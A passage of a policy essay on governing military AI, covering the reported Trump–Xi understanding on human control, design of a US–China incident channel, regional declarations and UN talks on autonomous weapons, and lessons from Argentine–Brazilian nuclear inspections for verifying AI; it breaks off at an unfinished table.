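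Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of it from the same interview. China's state news agency, Xinhua, described what Xi had told Trump, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The accounts differ in what they cover and in what they require of people:

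| Account | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Use of nuclear weapons | Human control |
| Bessent, first version | "any military decisions that SI makes" | Humans "always" involved |
| Bessent, second version | "major military actions" | AI not "autonomous" |
| Bessent, third version | Launch of a "major military operation" | A human involved |
| Xinhua, on Xi's remarks | AI in general | Joint work to keep it under "human control" |

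All three of Bessent's versions cover more than nuclear weapons, which would be a real advance on 2024. But the first would cover a patrol boat's decision to fire a warning shot, and the others probably would not. The first version is also odd if taken literally, because the AI makes the decision and a person is somehow involved. An officer who presses "approve" on 40 targets in a minute is involved, but few people would call that control.

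Xinhua reported that Xi proposed that the two countries "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". "Control" is a stronger word than Bessent used, but Xinhua's sentence does not mention military operations, and it describes a proposal Xi made to Trump, not an agreement between them. The two accounts therefore do not show that the two countries agreed on one rule. Bessent's remarks are evidence that the presidents discussed human involvement and that Washington is willing to claim a deal, but they are weaker evidence of what China believes it has promised.

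Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expects that meeting to deal with import duties and the tariff truce, so the details on military AI may have to wait for lower-ranking officials. Talks on AI in nuclear operations need specialists more than presidents, and CNAS had already called in May for holding them at working level.

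### What an incident channel must settle

The channel's name is an early difficulty because "super intelligence" suggests only the most powerful systems. A cheap patrol boat with a simple navigation program could also start a crisis. Defining an incident by its physical result, as suggested for Southeast Asia, would avoid disputes over which systems the channel covers.

Faked evidence should count too, even though it has no physical result. Suppose a video appears to show an American drone firing on Chinese fishermen, and millions of people see it before anyone establishes that software generated it. Both governments would be under pressure to respond to an attack that never happened. In the 2026 collection, Dong Ting of Tsinghua proposes that the two sides take a few hours to consult in such cases before making a political response. She also wants each country's systems to be able to read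 the other's labels recording where an image came from.

Past contacts between the two militaries give little reason to rely on defence ministers to answer a call in a crisis. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled planned talks between military commanders and a meeting on safety at sea. Six months later a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China said it was a civilian weather craft that had blown off course, while Washington called it a spy balloon. After an American fighter shot it down on 4 February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers. China declined, and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

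The Chinese balloon is a good test case for an AI crisis channel because it was uncrewed and China said its presence was unintended. The telephone line worked, and the two countries' top diplomats had spoken the day before the United States shot the balloon down. But China treated a call between ministers as a political gesture, which it did not want to make after the shootdown. An AI channel that depends on ministers would probably fail in the same way.

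It would be better for duty officers to answer messages, if both governments made this a routine task that needed no political approval. The first message should also be useful without a reply. If an uncrewed American boat stops obeying its operators near a Chinese ship, the Americans can send its position and course even if nobody in Beijing replies. This makes the owner, who knows most about the craft, responsible for the warning.

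Treasury Secretary Bessent worked on the September channel in the preparatory talks with Chinese officials. His involvement may have helped the two sides agree on it, but the Treasury is the wrong place to receive a call about a boat. The United States would also need a way to tell China that a boat is not American, because several U.S. allies may operate the same model and China could call the United States about a boat that the Philippines controls.

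During the Cuban missile crisis, one message from Khrushchev to Kennedy took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode. The hotline set up afterward, first used by leaders during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, gave them some time to check facts before they acted. Dong wants the AI arrangements to do the same. A process that takes a few hours might work for a suspicious video, but it would be too slow for a drone two minutes away from a destroyer.

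The timetable should therefore depend on the event. For events involving craft near another state's forces, the first message could be due within ten minutes, as suggested for India and Pakistan, and an explanation of the cause could follow later.

Qi sensibly proposes keeping the channel narrow. The two sides would use it to "verify whether a dangerous AI-related anomaly is real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", and would leave blame for later. They would exchange the time of the event, the sector affected, how confident they are about who caused it, any signs that it was faked, and the steps taken to contain it.

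In a hypothetical case, an American uncrewed boat hits a Chinese coast guard ship at 2:10 in the morning. At 2:20 the American duty officer tells the Chinese side that operators lost contact with the boat at 1:55, that it is unarmed and that nobody ordered it to approach. The officer also says that six other boats have the same software and that their operators are bringing them back. China can check on radar whether those boats turn round, so the United States doesn't have to hand over any code. If they do turn round, the explanation becomes more believable. If they keep coming, China has reason to prepare for an attack.

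Qi's template was probably not written for boats, since its "affected sector" and "spread" fields fit a cyber incident better. For a craft at sea, the form would also need to list the craft's course, speed, weapons and last order. The logs could go to a later review, where the disputes over access to software and records are harder to resolve.

An officer who reports a fault in good faith should face almost no penalty for being wrong. If he risks a public scandal when the fault turns out to be minor, the next officer will wait until he is sure, and by then it may be too late. Deliberately false reports need a different response, because a government could send a swarm of drones towards a disputed island, report a malfunction and hope that the other side holds its fire.

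A malfunction report should never oblige the other side to wait or give up its right to defend itself. A commander would weigh it against what the radar shows. If the two countries kept a shared list of reports, like the one suggested for Southeast Asia, a government that kept reporting convenient malfunctions would lose credibility. This penalty is mild, but it matters to a government that may later need others to believe that a malfunction was genuine.

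The message could also come from neither government. Someone could use AI to imitate an officer's voice and report an attack or a withdrawal. Kahl's measures include agreed procedures for verifying voices and text, and a promise that neither side will fake the other's communications. The officers on duty should practise these checks together, because failing to find a code word will delay a genuine warning.

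### Why both governments keep their promises vague

American leaders believe that they are ahead in AI and that precise rules would give something away. After the September summit Trump said that the United States led by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up". He also refused to put "brakes" on American AI. A detailed rule on human control could restrict systems that the Pentagon wants to use, and explaining the rule could show China how those systems work. American officials must also consider allies, who might object to a promise that limited their defence. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent insisted that the rivalry would not affect the military understanding.

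China is secretive for a different reason. Qi warns that AI could help a stronger rival find the weaker side's nuclear forces, a danger Pakistan also faces. A country that relies partly on hiding its missiles has good reason to avoid inspections and detailed exchanges. Xi has also told the armed forces to speed up "intelligentization", their term for adopting AI, and a precise limit could slow that down just as China is trying to catch up.

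Both governments can use general language about human control to look responsible without giving up any programme. Both declined to join the declaration of a summit in Spain on responsible military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. A private understanding between two presidents commits them to less than a text that dozens of other states could cite against them.

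Vagueness can be useful. Qi argues that even a principle without operational benchmarks would give the two powers a place to start, and the 2024 statement has served that purpose for Chinese scholars who want to extend it. If the presidents had insisted on defining "control" in Shenzhen, Bessent might have had nothing to announce. But each side could later accuse the other of breaking a promise they had understood differently. For example, if an autonomous American boat fired on a drone, China might call it a breach, while Washington might reply that firing on one drone is not a "major" action.

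The case for secrecy is much weaker for the channel itself. Neither military would learn anything about the other's software from a duty officer's number, a deadline for answering or a short form. The two governments could agree on those while still disagreeing about what human control means.

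## Regional declarations on autonomous weapons and the global talks

The United States and China have kept their promises on military AI vague, but many smaller states want a detailed global treaty. Groups of states in Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa issued three declarations on autonomous weapons between February 2023 and April 2024. All three call for binding global rules, but none sets rules for encounters between the forces of the states that issued it.

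### The Belén, CARICOM and Freetown texts

Costa Rica hosted the conference that produced the Belén Communiqué in February 2023. The states that joined it promised to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument" on autonomy in weapons. The quotation comes from Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, an article by two staff members of Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for such a treaty. The communiqué also calls meaningful human control "paramount", partly so that individuals remain accountable for what the weapons do.

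Sources differ on how many states joined. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, gives 33 in *Significant act of political leadership as 33 Latin American and Caribbean States* (2023), while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts 32. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023) lists only 29 states from the region at the conference, so a few governments must have joined without attending.

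The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted a more specific text in Port of Spain that September. Its main demands, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023), are to ban autonomous weapons that nobody can predict or control, ban those meant for use against people, and regulate the rest. CARICOM (2023) explains that the global debate had concentrated on war, whereas Caribbean governments also worry about gangs, policing and borders. Eleven CARICOM members had already attended the Costa Rican conference, so adding up the supporters of the two texts would count many states twice.

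Representatives of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) met in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024. Their *Communiqué of the Regional Conference* (2024) connects autonomous weapons with the region's experience of armed conflict, terrorism and badly regulated arms traffic. West African governments did not all agree on autonomous weapons. Mali and Niger had voted against a United Nations resolution on them the previous autumn, and had since announced that they were leaving ECOWAS.

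| | Belén Communiqué | CARICOM declaration | Freetown Communiqué |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 24 February 2023 | 6 September 2023 | 18 April 2024 |
| Who adopted it | 32 or 33 Latin American and Caribbean states | CARICOM states | Representatives of ECOWAS states |
| Treaty it seeks | Prohibitions and regulations | Bans on uncontrollable weapons and on those used against people; rules for the rest | Prohibitions and regulations |
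| Particular concern | Dehumanised warfare and loss of accountability | Gangs, policing and borders | Arms traffic, terrorism and harm to regional integration |
| Main promise | To promote negotiations | To work towards negotiations | To support negotiations and seek a common regional position |

A government that adopted the Freetown text could buy an autonomous weapon without breaking any of the text's four commitments. The representatives endorsed only "the process of working towards the emergence" of a common regional position. The main promises in the Belén and CARICOM texts also concern diplomacy. Compliance is easy to judge because anyone can check how a state votes and what its ambassadors propose, but it gives no information about the state's armed forces.

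The Ibero-American summit endorsed the Belén text in March 2023. Later that year, the ICRC's director for the Americas also pointed to a resolution of the Organization of American States and texts from two Central American bodies. In Africa, the regional human rights commission called for meaningful human control in 2021, and the African Group of states asked for a treaty the same year. The African Union's director of conflict management addressed the Freetown meeting (*Remarks by Dr. Alhaji Sarjoh Bah*, 2024). By contrast, Southeast Asia's defence ministers issued a statement on military AI in 2025 that does not commit them to seeking a treaty.

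### What the regions fear

Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands organised five regional consultations on military AI in 2025, with UNIDIR's help. Afina summarises them in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*. The meetings took place in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, two of them partly online. Officials attended, along with people from companies, universities, campaign groups and regional organisations. The United States joined the meeting for Europe and North America, while Asia-Pacific states met in Seoul. The regional format therefore separated governments that would have to agree on a code for the western Pacific.

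Participants consistently feared that AI-enabled weapons would spread to armed groups and that crises would escalate, including crises between nuclear-armed states. They also worried about combining AI with cyber tools and about insecure supply chains. Afina's summary attributes these views to "participants" without naming governments. Officials may speak more freely when their governments aren't named, but readers cannot tell whether a fear came from a major military power or from several small states, or whether any of them would repeat it in public.

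Another shared concern was states' unequal access to experts, data and equipment. Afina reports that this affects both the risks they see and the rules they can adopt. A code could help the poorest members by letting them borrow investigators from a neighbour or a regional body when they have to explain a malfunction.

At each consultation, participants worked through a fictional scenario. They considered what assurances they would want before buying AI for electronic warfare, surveillance swarms or decision support, and then how they would respond to an incident. A code has to cover these practical questions, which the three declarations largely leave out.

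Armed groups also make it harder to establish who is responsible for an attack. Suppose an armed group overruns an army base and takes six armed drones. A week later, one of them hits a customs post across the border. The wreckage carries the army's markings, so the neighbouring government has good reason to believe that the army attacked it. It would help if the army had to report stolen drones and their serial numbers to its neighbours within a day. A treaty banning the sale of such drones to armed groups would not help, because nobody sold them. West African states could agree on a reporting duty among themselves, but the Freetown Communiqué, which mentions the danger of armed groups, does not include one.

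### Summits and votes

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023. The summits produce voluntary principles for all military uses of AI. The Dutch government listed 57 countries that endorsed the first text. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of more than 80 participating countries endorsed the principles, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*, which relays a Reuters report. The principles concern human responsibility for AI-driven weapons, clear chains of command and, where possible, openness about oversight. France, Germany, Britain and Ukraine endorsed them, but the United States and China did not.

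Officials in A Coruña described a dilemma in which a state that restrains itself may fall behind a rival that does not. Poor relations between Washington and its European allies also discouraged some governments. The number of governments backing the texts fell from 57 in 2023 to 35 in 2026. The two texts differ, so the totals are not strictly comparable. But the principles had no legal force, so the drop suggests that some governments now regard even a voluntary text as a risk. Many states said in the UNIDIR consultations that they would rather discuss the subject in the United Nations.

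The General Assembly has taken up autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The table gives the votes in its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state.

| Year | For | Against | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | Governments' views on the weapons |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | Completion of the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations |
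| 2026 | 163 | 5 | Negotiations on rules |

Support in UN votes on autonomous weapons has stayed roughly level since 2023, while the requests have become more demanding. The 2023 resolution led to little more than a report on governments' views, the United Nations' *Sistemas de armas autónomos letales* (2024), but three years later 163 states asked for negotiations. The United Nations published the 2023 result. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) give the results for the next two years, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the latest.

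In 2023, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the first resolution, and China abstained. In 2026, the opponents were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United States had neither opposed the first resolution nor abstained on it.

The Assembly has also passed resolutions on military AI as a whole. The United States supported the 2024 resolution but opposed its successor in 2025, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted the 2025 text, resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to five, with five abstentions, according to the United Nations. The resolution encourages regional efforts and provided for an exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026 to consider next steps, not to adopt rules. The UN's disarmament office had to summarise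 the exchange for the Assembly that autumn.

### The review conference of November 2026

The General Assembly can ask for negotiations, but most of the detailed work takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty, adopted in 1980, already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

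The convention opened its seventh review conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Its expert group had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it should be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked states to spend one year negotiating a binding protocol based on those elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

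Russian objections about procedure forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings, and the final session ran past four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The states agreed to "develop" an instrument after some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. (Other accounts give the verb as "elaborate".) The experts now have two years to write the instrument and recommend its legal status, and it could still become a binding protocol.

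The difference between the verbs matters because a government that negotiates a treaty has accepted that there should be one. Under the new mandate, a state can help write detailed prohibitions for two years and then insist that they remain voluntary. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters it was a "significant achievement" and that a binding instrument was still possible, according to A News.

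Nakamitsu's view is defensible, given how little the talks had produced before. In 2023, Just Security found no substantive agreement from them since the guiding principles adopted in 2019. An instrument without legal force could also be useful, as older voluntary codes have been. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and they have not even agreed that there should be one.

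### Whether regional declarations build pressure

Campaigners had hoped that regional declarations would make such a result less likely. In *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023), the British campaign group Article 36 acknowledged that the Belén text sets no roadmap, but argued that it gave other regions a model and made it normal to work on the subject outside the weapons convention.

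Other regions followed the model. CARICOM adopted its declaration within seven months, and the Freetown Communiqué cites both earlier texts. The choice of forum also changed. Only four CARICOM members belonged to the weapons convention, according to a CARICOM official quoted by CaribMagPlus, so most Caribbean governments had no vote there. Their declaration encouraged work in the General Assembly, which took up the subject that autumn and later arranged talks open to all states. In 2026, three of the seven states that proposed negotiations were from the region that issued the Belén Communiqué.

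It is much less clear that the declarations increased the number of states that want a treaty. CARICOM counted over 90 such states in September 2023, and The News International put the number at nearly 100 in November 2026. The two counts may use different criteria, but they suggest little growth. Much of the support also predates the declarations. The African Group asked for a treaty in 2021, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 120 mostly developing countries, had also promoted one. Campaigners helped organise some of the regional meetings. Stop Killer Robots was a partner in the CARICOM conference, so that declaration is not entirely independent evidence of what the region's governments wanted.

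The declarations probably helped to widen the talks and move some of them to New York, though no one can know what the General Assembly would have done without them. They did not win over the military powers. As the number of regional texts grew, the United States went from supporting resolutions to opposing them. Its new position fits the Trump administration's wider resistance to international control of AI. Regional pressure seems to work best on governments that already sympathise but have not made the subject a priority.

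### When the military powers stay outside

The United States and Russia sent observers to the Costa Rican conference in 2023, and both opposed binding rules in Geneva three years later. Neither lost anything by staying outside the Belén Communiqué, because it gives its members no leverage over non-members. Regional declarations that call for a global treaty depend on non-members more than any other kind of regional text does.

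Campaigners attribute the resistance to a wish to develop these weapons freely, but the objectors give other reasons. The American delegation said that the 2025 resolution on military AI could lead to a "global governance regime" with "centralized control over a critical technology". In February 2026 the United States also voted against a UN scientific panel on AI, which is not about weapons. Its representative said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence (AP, 2026). Russia and China both voted for the panel, so Russia does not share the American objection to a UN role. Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough to cover autonomous weapons and that the weapons convention is the right place to discuss them.

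The American argument is weak against a regional code. An agreement between neighbours on distances and telephone calls would create no central authority, and the United States agreed to an incident channel with China in September 2026. The Russian argument does not cover this kind of code either, because humanitarian law governs how forces fight, not how two governments handle a drone that crosses a border by mistake in peacetime.

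India objects to the regional approach itself. In November 2026 the First Committee approved a resolution by Pakistan and Belarus that favours pursuing conventional arms control mainly within regions. The vote was 180 to two, with India and Israel against, according to PTI's *India, Israel Vote Against UNGA Draft On Regional Conventional Arms Control* (2026). India's representative said the resolution assumed that states' security concerns "politely stop at their regional borders", and called it unrealistic to preserve a balance within a region. He also complained that the United Nations had already produced three sets of guidelines on the subject, in 1993, 1999 and 2017.

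India has a strong case against regional ceilings on weapons because of China, but not against rules of conduct near a shared border, such as a duty to report a stray missile.

Whether a regional text is weak without the great powers therefore depends on what it requires. A treaty that bans uncontrollable weapons would achieve little if the main producers stayed out. But neighbours can commit, without any outside power, to reporting stolen drones, keeping uncrewed craft apart and returning wreckage. Regions have accepted limits on themselves before. ECOWAS adopted a binding convention on small arms in 2006, and Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear sites.

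The Just Security article argues that voluntary measures, including codes of conduct, let governments appear to act while they avoid new law. By that argument, a regional code would probably be a distraction. The loss of support for the REAIM principles strengthens the argument, since a voluntary approach has not kept the major powers' support either. The article is also right that a rule on telephone calls would not protect civilians from a weapon that chooses its own targets.

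A treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out much of what could start a war by accident. The patrol aircraft that collided over the disputed reef was autonomous but unarmed, so neither a ban on weapons that attack people nor a rule on human control over targeting would have applied to it. A weapons treaty also might not cover the decision-support system that rated the collision as a probable ramming. States that want a treaty can agree on rules for such incidents while the experts in Geneva work on their text.

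## Inspection between rivals: Argentina and Brazil, and the harder case of AI

Many of the rules that neighbours could adopt by themselves need no inspectors, because radar shows where a drone flew and an officer knows whether the other side telephoned. A ceiling of fifty armed autonomous aircraft, or a ban on certain targeting software, would need much closer checks. Argentina and Brazil have accepted such checks on their nuclear industries since the early 1990s, with each sending inspectors into the other's plants to confirm that nobody is diverting material for a bomb. Their experience is good evidence that neighbours with a history of rivalry can inspect each other, but uranium is far easier to track than software.

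### From separate programmes to a joint agency

For years Argentina and Brazil insisted on an independent nuclear policy. According to the Stimson Center, both opposed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main global agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and would not let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their nuclear material. They also refused the full obligations of the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. Neither country had a bomb, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons, so each had some reason to wonder whether the other was seeking one.

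Argentina and Brazil's rapprochement began with a dispute over the Paraná river. Argentina lies downstream of Itaipú, a dam that Brazil and Paraguay own jointly, and it argued with Brazil over the river throughout the 1970s. According to a history from the London School of Economics, the two countries' military governments settled the dispute in 1979. Both also objected to US President Jimmy Carter's anti-nuclear policies, which threatened their nuclear programmes. They agreed to exchange nuclear information and materials, and in May 1980 a Brazilian president visited Argentina for the first time in more than four decades.

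Elected governments replaced the generals in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. The two countries' physics societies had already asked in December 1983 for mutual control of nuclear activities. Americas Quarterly (2015) describes how the new presidents, Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil, exchanged gestures of trust. When they first met, Alfonsín asked to see the Itaipú dam and invited Sarney to Pilcaniyeu, an Argentine enrichment site. In return, Sarney received Alfonsín at Aramar, its Brazilian counterpart. Scientists and technicians from the two countries also began to visit each other's installations.

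These visits proved little about what the plants produced, because a president on a tour sees only what his hosts show him. But they made it harder for officials to argue that such places were too secret for foreigners to enter. The new relationship also survived the discovery of two large shafts at Serra do Cachimbo in northern Brazil. The newspaper Folha de São Paulo revealed them in August 1986 and reported that the air force had drilled them. The shafts looked suitable for an underground nuclear test. The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* counts them as the third of three crises, after the dam and Argentina's announcement that it could enrich uranium. It credits the two presidents with taking "a leap of faith" when they could have competed harder.

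On 18 July 1991 Argentina and Brazil signed an agreement to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. It created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). That December the two governments and ABACC signed a further agreement with the IAEA, which took effect in March 1994. Both countries then put the Treaty of Tlatelolco into effect at home and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Marzo (2025), ABACC's secretary.

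Argentina and Brazil had objected to the Treaty of Tlatelolco partly because other members could demand special inspections, which they feared would cause conflicts. An amendment left these inspections to the IAEA alone. A code on military AI could likewise leave inspections to a technical agency, whose request to examine a crashed drone would be less provocative than one from a neighbour's defence ministry.

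### How the inspections work

ABACC's governing commission has two members from each country, and its secretariat has six from each. The secretary and deputy secretary swap roles every year. Each country's inspectors check the other country's sites. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the inspectors work in the two countries' nuclear industries, and ABACC calls them in for particular missions rather than employing them full-time. A Brazilian engineer who knows how a fuel plant works may therefore spend a few days looking for irregularities in an Argentine one.

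Their main method is material accounting, which resembles a stock check in a warehouse. Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 300 and ships 250. It should hold 1,050. If the inspectors measure only 1,040, the operator has to explain the missing 10 kilograms, which could be a measurement error, residue in the pipes or a diversion. Cameras record what happens between visits, and a broken seal shows that somebody has opened a container.

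In 2024 ABACC carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and 61 further visits to check that plants matched their declared designs. Its inspectors took 1,581 measurements with portable instruments, applied 1,265 seals and collected 49 samples of nuclear material. They also took 56 environmental samples, which laboratories check for uranium particles. For much of April to September they were at Brazil's Angra 2 power station almost continuously while it moved spent fuel into dry storage. The year's inspections took 543 inspector-days, 387 of them in Brazil. ABACC's figures for 2025 are similar, with 119 inspections and 75 facilities under its system.

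ABACC found no evidence in 2024 that either country had broken its commitments. But the two governments run ABACC together and might both prefer to overlook an embarrassing problem, so the IAEA's involvement matters to everyone else. Marzo says ABACC has carried out more than 3,500 inspections, most of them with the IAEA. The arrangement is still active, and a committee of the two governments and the two agencies met in Rio de Janeiro on 3 November 2026.

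Brazil's plan to power naval vessels with nuclear reactors will be a harder test. World Nuclear News' *Grossi praises Brazil's contributions to nuclear development* quotes the IAEA's head saying that ABACC's importance "will only grow" because of it. A naval reactor is a military use of nuclear energy but not a weapon, and a close look at one could reveal how the vessel performs. The inspectors will have to account for the fuel without learning too much about the vessel, and anyone who inspected a military drone would have the same problem.

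### How much inspection contributed

The rivalry had begun to ease more than a decade before ABACC's inspectors started work, so ABACC cannot have ended it. Civilian rule does not explain the whole change either, because military governments made the water deal. The Stimson Center attributes the reversal in nuclear policy to domestic political change and better relations between the countries. It describes the nuclear measures as part of a broad improvement in economic, political and military relations that began in the late 1970s.

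The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concludes that the political rivalry between Argentina and Brazil never developed into a nuclear one. If so, the inspectors mostly confirmed what both governments already believed. But the finding rests partly on oral history, and people who helped to make peace may remember less suspicion than they felt at the time. The shafts at Cachimbo would also have given Argentina reason to worry.

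Inspection probably contributed most after 1991. A yearly inspection plan continues when a president leaves office, unlike the personal trust between two presidents. The inspections also gave other countries evidence that friendly visits could not have provided. They may also have helped civilian governments monitor their own armed forces, which had run some of the most sensitive work.

The political scientist Jane Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic upheaval can make arms control possible. In her account, states that used to rely on informal understandings turn to lightly monitored agreements, while states that expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. Argentina and Brazil only partly fit this pattern. Political change helped them, but they adopted intensive inspections after years of increasingly friendly contact.

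India and Pakistan exchange lists of nuclear sites without inspecting them, and the United States and China still disagree about whether American patrols should be near Chinese-held reefs. If either pair began with mutual inspection of military software, it would be starting at a stage that Argentina and Brazil took 12 years to reach.

### Why software is harder to inspect than uranium

Material accounting works because removing a kilogram of uranium from a store leaves less in the store. An engineer who copies targeting software onto a memory card leaves the original where it was, so no stock check would show a loss. Software can also change soon after an inspection. Inspectors could confirm on Monday that fifty patrol aircraft lack the software to choose targets, and technicians could install it in an update on Tuesday.

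It is also unclear what an inspector of military AI would measure. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts checked compliance with a 1987 treaty that banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked identical from outside. The experts told the missiles apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. AI has no comparable test. Researchers can examine the inside of a neural network, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive, so an inspector with full access to a drone's model could still be unable to tell when the drone would fire.

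Even a test that worked might be unacceptable to the state under inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use a mathematical model of two states, one of which might secretly arm while the other tries to find out. The first state can stay closed, which leaves its rival with spies and satellites, or open itself to inspectors. For an agreement with inspections to last, it has to meet two requirements:

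- **Transparency:** the chance of catching a secret build-up has to be high enough to deter it.
- **Security:** the inspectors must not learn so much that their own government would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

Giving inspectors more access makes cheating easier to detect but also reveals more about how to attack the host. An agreement is possible if some level of access would reassure the visitor without endangering the host. Otherwise there will be no agreement, even though both sides would be better off with one. In the model, an agreement is always possible when inspections reveal nothing of military value except whether the host is complying, however strong the temptation to cheat.

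Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use their findings to overthrow the regime. Washington took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the dispute helped bring about the 2003 war. The suspicion had some basis, since Iraq did plan to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. Likewise, a government that refuses to let a neighbour inspect its drone software may be cheating, or it may only fear that the neighbour will learn how to defeat the drones.

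Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to ensure Germany stayed militarily inferior. Britain resisted them because they would have exposed its own weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period limited only large warships, which each navy could count through espionage. Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in negotiations throughout the Cold War. Their three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, though fear of inspection did not necessarily cause all of it.

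In their model, Coe and Vaynman assume that inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would be certain to detect cheating. That assumption is reasonable for missiles or reactors but fails for AI, because even complete access might not settle whether an AI model complies. A government could therefore accept all the security risk of an inspection and still fail to reassure its neighbour.

### Telling military from civilian technology

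Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, yet states have managed to limit some and not others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain the difference by two properties. One is how easily an outsider can distinguish the military version from the civilian one. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which they call integration. When the two versions are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely. When integration is high, close inspection is more dangerous because it reveals information unrelated to the agreement.

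Inspectors need a great deal of access to tell civilian nuclear work from military work, because the same plant can serve a power station or a bomb. But nuclear plants usually stand apart from other industry, so a Brazilian engineer who inspects one in Argentina learns little about the Argentine army. This partly explains why the two countries could accept such thorough checks.

Technologies that are both hard to distinguish and highly integrated fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone". They include drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and post-1970 space technology in this group. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. A spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans said the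 shuttle would never serve as a weapon, but they struggled to prove this without exposing other secrets. The talks failed, as did two later rounds.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, and call the obstacles to limiting it "insurmountable". Their evidence does not support quite so strong a word. They studied 24 technologies and deliberately left out those that only improve other weapons, which is how they describe much of AI. Only five technologies fell into the dead zone, and one of them, biotechnology, produced a treaty, although nobody can properly verify compliance. Their prediction about AI plausibly extends the theory, but their data do not test it.

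The history of long-range rockets offers some hope, because weapons can become easier to distinguish from similar technology. An attempt to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets still used large open pads. Satellite images could show the difference, the United States stopped demanding inspections, and it agreed on limits with the Soviet Union.

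Neighbours could agree to keep armed autonomous aircraft visibly separate from unarmed ones, for example by flying the armed ones only from three named bases and never from a runway that unarmed aircraft use. A satellite photograph of an armed aircraft anywhere else would be evidence of a breach. The rule would still not reveal what the software in the unarmed aircraft could do, and it would not work for drones small enough to launch from a van.

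### What outsiders can observe

For the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. But others can then respond to a breach only after the damage is done. How serious this is depends on the commitment. If a drone flies too close to a ship, the victim can complain afterwards, but a surprise attack by a thousand drones could decide a war. The table lists commitments from easiest to hardest to check.

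| Commitment about | What an outsider can observe | What a closer check would expose |
|---|---|---|
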